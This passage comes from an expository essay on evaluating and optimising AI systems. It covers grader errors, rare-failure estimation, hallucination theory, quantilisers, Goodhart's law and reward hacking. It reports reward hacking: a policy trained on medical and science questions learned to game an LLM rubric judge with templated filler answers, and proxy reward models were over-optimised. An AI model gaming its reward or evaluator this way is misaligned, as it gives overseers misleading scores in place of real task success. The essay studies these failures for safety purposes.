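The error rate also combines false passes with false rejections, which are good answers that the grader fails. In the original test the grader made 10 of each. A grader that made 20 false passes and no false rejections on the same 1,000 answers would also have an error rate of 2 per cent, but it would pass 4 per cent of the bad answers instead of 2 per cent. A pupil would mind a false rejection more, while the textbook publisher would mind a false pass more, because choosing the best of many drafts can favour false passes. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by changing the score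 an answer needs to pass, but this increases the other kind.

### Where errors come from

No grader can avoid every error. If teachers pass a certain borderline answer 70 per cent of the time, the best a grader can do is always pass it, which means disagreeing with them 30 per cent of the time. More examples will not reduce this disagreement, although a clearer marking standard might.

Other errors come from too little data. A grader that has been trained on three answers about tides will probably misjudge some of the next hundred, and more marked answers from the same schools should help. More data will not help if the model is too simple for the task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely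 out of", the model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

Wrong labels, like those in the Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, are harder to notice. If the same teachers mark both the training answers and the held-back ones, any consistent mistake will appear in both, and the test will count the grader as correct when it repeats that mistake.

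D'Amour and colleagues add underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure could return many models that do about equally well on held-back data. In one of their simulations, a program learns from the early weeks of an epidemic, when cases grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D. Here β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The early data determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit the observed cases equally well, but their predictions for the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

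Underspecification need not raise the error rate on familiar inputs, but it leaves the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to chance. On heavily pixelated images, the 50 ResNet models averaged 19.7 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times that on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which models would do better on pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that did as well as possible there would have used it. Retraining with different random seeds can help distinguish the two problems. If every copy makes the same mistake in the new setting, the training data are the more likely source. If the copies make different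 mistakes, the training procedure is underspecified.

### What a clean test shows

If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so n trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For 10 million trials without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10 million, which would still allow about 300 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. The limit holds only if the trials come from the same distribution as the later uses and the testers recognise every failure.

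Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that considers one crash worse than the loss of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95 per cent confident that the car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, the company would need to drive it about 300 million miles without a crash.

The same problem also appeared in a simulation where a humanoid robot had to stay standing. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training took about 300,000 episodes, and a random test of that length would still have had a 6.5 per cent chance of missing every fall. These falls happened without a distributional shift, since the test episodes started from the same distribution of poses as the training episodes.

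### Estimating rarer failures

Testers can find rare failures in fewer trials by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause them. Uesato and colleagues trained a second model to predict failure from the starting conditions, using records from training, when earlier versions of the agent failed more often. They then drew many ordinary starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. For the typical humanoid agent, this method took 33 episodes to find a fall instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198.

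To estimate how common failures are, rather than only find them, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. This draws inputs from a distribution s that makes failures common, then corrects for the change by counting each failure as p(x)/s(x), where p(x) is the input's ordinary probability. A failure on an input that the test made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence, the method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000. It predicts failures from those of earlier agents, so it relies on the final agent failing in similar ways. If the predictor misses a type of failure, the estimate will often be too low.

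The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has studied cases where even a guided search might never find a failure. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which runs a model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside it, and calculates how often numbers drawn from that distribution would produce the rare output. Activation extrapolation does not require an example of the failure, which could matter when examples are infeasible to find. For a cryptographic hash function, for instance, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but easy to estimate how often a random input would give it.

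ARC tested both approaches on language models of one, two and four layers, with target outputs whose true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Both did better than random testing, and importance sampling did best. But each target was a single token (a word or piece of a word), and the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens. Harmful behaviour by a chatbot usually spans many tokens and occurs in reply to text that is far less random.

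In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that may not have occurred in testing. A chatbot's answers vary, so every request has some probability p of producing a given bad behaviour, even if the first answer is harmless. The researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

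When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for a rough warning, but the fit depends on only ten scores, so a few unusual requests can change it considerably. They also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. In most of their experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so they did not count the same instructions in other words.

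A more recent method evaluates whole answers instead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

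Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives less often. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, a learned grader judged the answer harmful for 1.6 per cent of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it found at least one harmful answer for 74 per cent. With this many samples, even rare grader errors matter. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. With the same number of samples from another model, Olmo-3-7B, it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9 per cent of requests, so its false alarm rate is probably lower than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

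Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent. The two versions look equally familiar to a person, so the familiarity of a request's meaning predicts e(x) poorly.

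### How errors create shift

An error can also put a system in a situation it was not trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed policies that learn by copying an expert, as a self-driving car might copy a human driver. The training examples contain only situations the expert encountered, but when the policy is used, its own actions determine which situations come next.

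Suppose a task has T steps and the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in familiar situations. Its first error occurs on a familiar input, but that error may leave the car at an angle to the lane that never arose when the human was driving. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too. Summing over the steps at which the first error could occur gives an expected total of about εT²/2 wrong steps, which grows with the square of T. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 steps, the policy would get about 5 steps wrong per run on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did not affect later steps.

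An ordinary error causes the distributional shift that does most of the damage here, so engineers can intervene in two places. They can reduce ε with more demonstrations, or they can let the policy drive and ask the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches. With the second approach, total error grows only in proportion to T, provided a policy can recover quickly from a mistake.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to T rather than T², even without asking the expert again. The result assumes that the policy is trained with logarithmic loss, the standard measure in language-model training, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, and the set of policies that training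 can choose from must include the expert's. Finally, the expert must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation.

Their proof uses the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions and meet the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and the shift after the first disagreement does not affect it. The expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by the largest reward available in a run. Training with logarithmic loss reduces this chance as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the run.

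Foster and colleagues confirm that Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound cannot be improved if ε is all one knows. Error also grows with task length if the policy learns separate parameters for each step or, in the worst case, if the expert acts partly at random. But in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that runs of different lengths were comparable, the learners did no worse relative to the expert on longer runs. Compounding error is therefore a risk in long tasks, but it cannot be predicted from task length alone.

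### From classifying statements to generating them

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that these "originate simply as errors in binary classification". Their main result concerns base models, which are trained only to imitate a large collection of text.

They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that all the training text is valid. They then define a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The language model becomes a classifier for this test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They prove that

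rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the statements the model accepts.

Suppose the model has to state the birthday of someone it has no information about, and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies half of the test, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.73 per cent.

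The proof treats false passes and false rejections differently. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the language model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes generate it. A false rejection only means that the model gives a true statement too little probability. Calibration implies that much of the missing probability goes to false statements.

The formula's guarantee depends on calibration. A model that always answers "I don't know" misclassifies the true birthday just as the guessing model does, but it never states a false one. If the training text always gives a date, δ is 1 for this model and the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They argue that ordinary pretraining makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling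 its probabilities.

The classifier is the language model itself with a threshold, so the theorem relates two properties of one model. It therefore does not show that poor classification causes false statements. A separately trained classifier could do much better on the same statements. The test's false statements also have zero probability in the training distribution, so its misclassification rate is not an error rate on familiar inputs in the usual sense. The rate of generated errors is closer to an error rate on familiar inputs, because in the version of the theorem with prompts, the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training.

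For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete prediction. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This prediction requires a great deal of data. With a million training examples and perfect calibration, the theorem's correction terms reduce the guaranteed error rate from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

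Kalai and colleagues try to distinguish errors caused by distributional shift, where a question is unlike the training data, from errors caused by a poor model for the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that a poor model was probably a greater factor than distributional shift. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on limited memory. *Innovation* (2026) keeps the framework of the 2023 paper but looks for the simplest condition that implies hallucination.

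Developers could use further training to teach models to admit uncertainty, but models still guess afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is 10 per cent sure of a date still scores better on average by guessing. They propose telling models to answer only above a stated confidence t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would gain one. The current scoring can reward guessing even when every answer is marked correctly, because it leaves out the value of admitting uncertainty.

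## Optimisation pressure and reward hacking

A scoring rule that rewards guessing has no effect on a model until a process such as training or best-of-n sampling uses the scores. Optimisation pressure is how strongly such a process favours a high proxy score. There are several ways to measure it, and their results can differ by very large factors.

### Measures of pressure

The easiest optimisation process to analyse is best-of-n, which draws n independent outputs from a base model and keeps the one with the highest score. An output y can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n · p(y), where p(y) is the probability that a single draw produces y. So best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, and it never produces an output to which the base model assigns zero probability.

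Few outputs come close to this limit. Suppose ties are negligible, and let F be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score below y. The output y is selected when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower, so its density ratio is n · Fⁿ⁻¹. With n = 100, the ratio is nearly 100 for the highest-scoring outputs, 37 for an output at the 99th percentile, and about 10⁻²⁸ for one at the median.

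Researchers often summarise these ratios with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs of the new policy. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the logarithm of the ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln F, and the average of ln F over the winners is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound in general. The true figure is lower when a model often repeats itself, and it is zero for a model that writes the same draft every time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that can put more weight on large ratios. At the extreme, where only the largest ratio counts,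 the bound becomes ln n, which again means a ratio of at most n.

All these figures compare the new policy with the base model, whose outputs may differ in distribution from the data the grader learned from. The textbook publisher's grader learned from pupils' answers, but the 100 drafts it scores come from a language model. Choosing among those drafts makes any given answer at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base model. The earlier change from pupils' writing to a model's writing has no such limit.

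Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on the ratio between the probability the trained policy gives a text and the probability the base model gave it. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near the base model. But this divergence is an average of the log ratio over the policy's outputs, so it can be small even when some ratios are huge. Suppose a policy behaves like the base model 99 per cent of the time and otherwise produces one particular text, to which the base model gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Its divergence is only about 2.2 nats, less than that of best-of-100 sampling, but that text is now 10⁹⁸ times more likely.

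KL divergence can also increase when a policy changes in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true value, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike.

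An older proposal measures optimisation in bits, with taking the best of 2ᵏ random samples counting as k bits. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a forum post, objects that most optimisers do not sample at random. Gradient descent, the usual training method, follows the local slope and can reach solutions that random sampling would almost never find. A long search does not necessarily indicate high optimisation pressure, because the search may just be inefficient. The post suggests watching for extreme scores and inputs, but does not develop a measure from them.

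The largest density ratio is the most useful of these measures for judging how much damage a flawed grader can do, because it limits how much more often any single mistake can occur. It is also the hardest to control in reinforcement learning, though one proposal fixes its value in advance.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilisers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, described the idea in an announcement, *New paper* (2015). A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected score. A quantiliser instead ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

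The proof that this limits harm is short. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. The top fraction has total probability q, so scaling it up to 1 multiplies each action's probability by 1/q. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets only the part that fits.) The quantiliser's probability Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a cost that the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Then

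Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution has an expected hidden cost at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a human trader's average trade does £5 of damage that the profit figures omit, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent of such trades does at most £500 of damage per trade on average. A maximiser has no such bound and could choose a trade that crashes the market.

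Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on the density ratio achieves a higher expected score. Best-of-100 and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 both have a maximum density ratio of 100, but the quantiliser's choice is at the 99.5th percentile on average, while the best-of-100 winner is at about the 99th. The two methods therefore apply equal pressure as measured by the maximum density ratio, but the quantiliser applies more as measured by KL divergence, at 4.6 nats against 3.6.

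The guarantee allows for hidden costs but not for large hidden benefits. A quantiliser may stop taking ordinary human actions that do a great deal of good the score misses, and the guarantee does not count that loss. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that with no limit on hidden benefits or hidden costs, only copying the base distribution exactly has any guarantee. If only the costs are limited, either copying or outright maximising gives a better guarantee than quantilising. *when to use quantilization*, a forum post, explains that the base distribution matters so much because a teacher may forget to list some failures but should not often make those mistakes in the demonstrations.

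A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a whole sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the base distribution, so the limit on a single choice only weakly constrains a long task. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores. A hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel and stay up. A pinball program could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. In all three tasks, programs trained to maximise the score got high scores but did badly at the real task. Quantilisers did better than these programs, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. In pinball, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee,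 they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's quantilisers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded attempts, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

### Whether each variant of Goodhart's law needs a shift

A limit on the density ratio applies whatever is wrong with the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal. Selection always changes how often outputs occur, so it is more informative to ask whether the relation between score and value also has to differ for the outputs that selection favours.

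**Regressional Goodhart** needs no such difference. The score is the true value plus noise, and choosing a high score means choosing some of each. Let value and noise be independent, both with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and suppose a draft scores 4. Since value and noise have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so the draft's expected value is 2. For other normal distributions with mean 0, the share that goes to value is

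Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the value, a score of 4 implies an expected value of only 0.8.

About one draft in 430 scores above 4. An equally selective perfect grader would accept only drafts with a value above 2.8, so noise wastes part of the selection effort. But a draft's expected value is half its score whether the draft is bad, ordinary or among the very best, and the grader's error on the winner is no worse than its known noise implies. Because expected value keeps rising with the score, however strict the selection, this variant alone leads to disappointing results rather than harmful ones.

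**Extremal Goodhart** does require a distributional shift, because the score tracks value over the usual range and selection moves outputs beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two cases. In the first, the grader may have learned a rule that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a nearly straight part of a curve. In the second, the world may work differently at the extremes, as when wind-speed instruments read low in winds stronger than they were built for. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may learn to favour length without limit, even though extra words stop helping at some point. The shift can occur even when the very long answers lie inside the support of the training distribution.

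In **causal Goodhart**, an action creates the difference between the score and the value. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the pupils anything. In another, a builder uses a good model of wind speeds to place so many windmills that they slow the wind. In the terms used for labelled data, the action changes the probability of a given value at a given score, which is a concept shift. This can happen without an extreme score or much optimisation pressure. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* gives the example of someone who moves a cup closer to a wall to catch more water and breaks it. Choosing among finished drafts can cause this failure only if the choice changes the grader or its surroundings.

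**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent with its own goal, and can occur with or without a distributional shift. The agent can alter the world, as in the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. It can also exploit noise, even when the noise is no larger or stranger than usual. Suppose a regulator plans to keep whatever scores highest on value plus noise. An agent that knows this can arrange beforehand for the things it wants to coincide with positive noise, so that the regulator's selection favours them.

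So only the extremal variant depends on a distributional shift caused by selection. A high score followed by a disappointing result does not show that such a shift has occurred, because the regressional variant predicts the same pattern even when all the outputs are familiar.

### Heavy-tailed noise

In the regressional case, value keeps rising only if the distribution is suitable, as the normal distribution is. Very large noise is so rare under a normal distribution that a high score most likely combines fairly large noise with fairly high value. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is large, the cause is usually one extreme term.

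Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens then. Let V be the true value and X the error, and let the score be V + X. Their theorem assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. X has to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail: for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. And V must have a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that for some p > 1

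tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected value of V for outputs that score at least t returns to its average over all outputs as t goes to infinity, so in the limit, selecting for high scores does not improve V.

Suppose an output's score is its true value V plus noise X, where V is standard normal and X exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. With no selection, the average value is 0. Among outputs that score at least 4, about one in 36, the average value is 1.1. At a threshold of 20, which one output in 7,900 reaches, the average falls to 0.15. At a threshold of 100, which about one output in a million reaches, it is 0.03, barely better than with no selection. The average falls because high scores come almost entirely from noise. The noise reaches 20 about once in 8,000 outputs, whereas a value of 20 would be 20 standard deviations above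 average, which never happens in practice.

In this example, the grader's noise has the same distribution for every output, so the grader never gets worse. Selection fails only because it picks the rare outputs whose scores have enormous errors.

The result reverses if the noise has a light enough tail. Kwa and colleagues assume that, as t grows, the chance of the noise exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of it exceeding t, which is true of normal noise. If V is also independent of X and has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

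Heavy tails also make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the base model's scores average 0 and exceed x with probability 1/x³ when x is large. If a policy raises the probability of a score above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats because the change affects one output in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence, with no more true value than the base model. The proof does not show that training would find such a policy.

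Whether error is independent of value matters as much as how heavy its tails are, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Value is standard normal. For outputs with a value between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it is zero. The grader is unbiased at every level of value and its errors have light tails. Yet nearly all very high scores go to outputs with values between −1 and 1, since only those can have errors. Kwa and colleagues state that expected value falls back to 0 under extreme selection, but the correct limit is 1, because the best outputs in that range need the smallest error to reach a high threshold. Their point still holds, since value stops rising however strict the selection. If the errors occurred only for values between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is worse than choosing at random.

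Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. Its scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens did not clearly show whether the tails were heavy. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for so large a divergence. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in that model, but they measured scores rather than errors, and their search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

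A developer could remove a heavy tail by squashing every score into the range from 0 to 1. This helps when a policy is trained on average reward, because no single output can then dominate the average. It does not change which draft best-of-n selects, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which squashing preserves.

### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Noise, tails and thresholds all describe how far a particular kind of selection goes wrong. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a stricter question, whether a proxy could ever lead a search astray. Take a set of policies, and let J₁ and J₂ be the expected rewards that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ in the set such that

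J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the proxy reward but reduces the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally when their values differ can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is unsafe, because cleaning the other two rooms scores 2 but is worth 2.5,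 while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 but is worth 3.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot may act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, for example, a policy that cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but nearly halves the true reward.

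Skalse and colleagues show that pairs of reward functions are almost always hackable. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable over all policies, including those that begin with a random choice, and neither is constant. Then some policy must be best under both functions, and some policy must be worst under both. A mixture of these two policies follows the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's expected reward rises steadily under each function. Any other policy π therefore has the same expected reward as the mixture with λ = α under the first function, and the mixture with λ = β under the second, for some α and β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them is better than π under one function and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α equals β for every policy, and both functions rank all policies identically.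 Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies whose choices depend only on the current situation.

A proxy is therefore unhackable over all such policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not remove this restriction. For a finite set of policies, as with the robot that makes definite choices, there are always less trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward.

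This result is strong, but it rests on a very demanding definition. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, however unlikely a search is to move between them and however little true reward would be lost. A grader with normally distributed noise is hackable in this sense, although stricter selection on its scores always raises expected value. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of safety for nearly every proxy, but measurement is needed to predict how much value a given amount of optimisation pressure will gain or lose.

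### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring true value at every stage of optimisation would take a great many human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used its comparisons between pairs of answers from a language model to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

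The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats). It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which is a better test than fitting a curve to existing data.

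Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence.

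Gao and colleagues interpret the constants through Goodhart's law. They attribute the steady shortfall between proxy and gold scores, which affects α, to regressional Goodhart. Normally distributed noise cannot make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall, and with it most of β, to extremal Goodhart, as the policy leaves the proxy's training distribution. But they did not measure whether the proxy's errors occurred on unfamiliar answers. Because open reward models seem to have light-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that error and value depend on each other, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make an answer worse. They do not rule out that the OpenAI reward models had heavier tails.

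The best-of-n runs rule out one version of the shift explanation, in which the selected answers were impossible under the initial policy. The gold model had labelled answers from that policy, and best-of-n only chooses among answers the policy produces. Even at n = 60,000, no answer became more than 60,000 times likelier. That is still an enormous change in frequency, and whether it counts as a shift depends on the definition, as with the Sudoku grids that end in 7.

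The experiment also uses a larger model, the gold model, in place of human judgement. It therefore measures how far a small model departs from the larger one, and cannot show where both depart from what people want.

Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy on human preferences directly, with no separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement learning formula still fits. A separate reward model is therefore not necessary for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, the effect of the amount of preference data. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. They prove that a divergence of K nats can raise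 the average true value by at most σ√(2K), which is 2.7σ for best-of-100. The gain is also limited by M, the number of comparisons in the training data, and overall it grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold score well, though a plain logarithm did about equally well for the smallest proxies. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the data. The formula suggests that increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would produce only about 40 per cent more gain.

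### Rubrics and a second judge

By 2026, developers often used rubrics, lists of criteria for each question, to train models on open-ended tasks. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted fraction it marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would learn to exploit such a judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of questions and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers.

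The training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. At around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The training reward looked excellent throughout, so a developer watching only that would have kept training well past the best version.

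Yang and colleagues interpret the gap cautiously, since the stronger judge also makes mistakes and may simply be stricter. A fixed difference in strictness would shift one curve, but could not make it fall while the other rises. A stronger judge whose mistakes changed along with the policy could produce that pattern, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. Such a template can satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" on every question without answering any of them. The training judge's disagreements with the stronger judge were also almost all in one direction. It passed many criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but rejected at most 3.1 per cent that the stronger judge passed.

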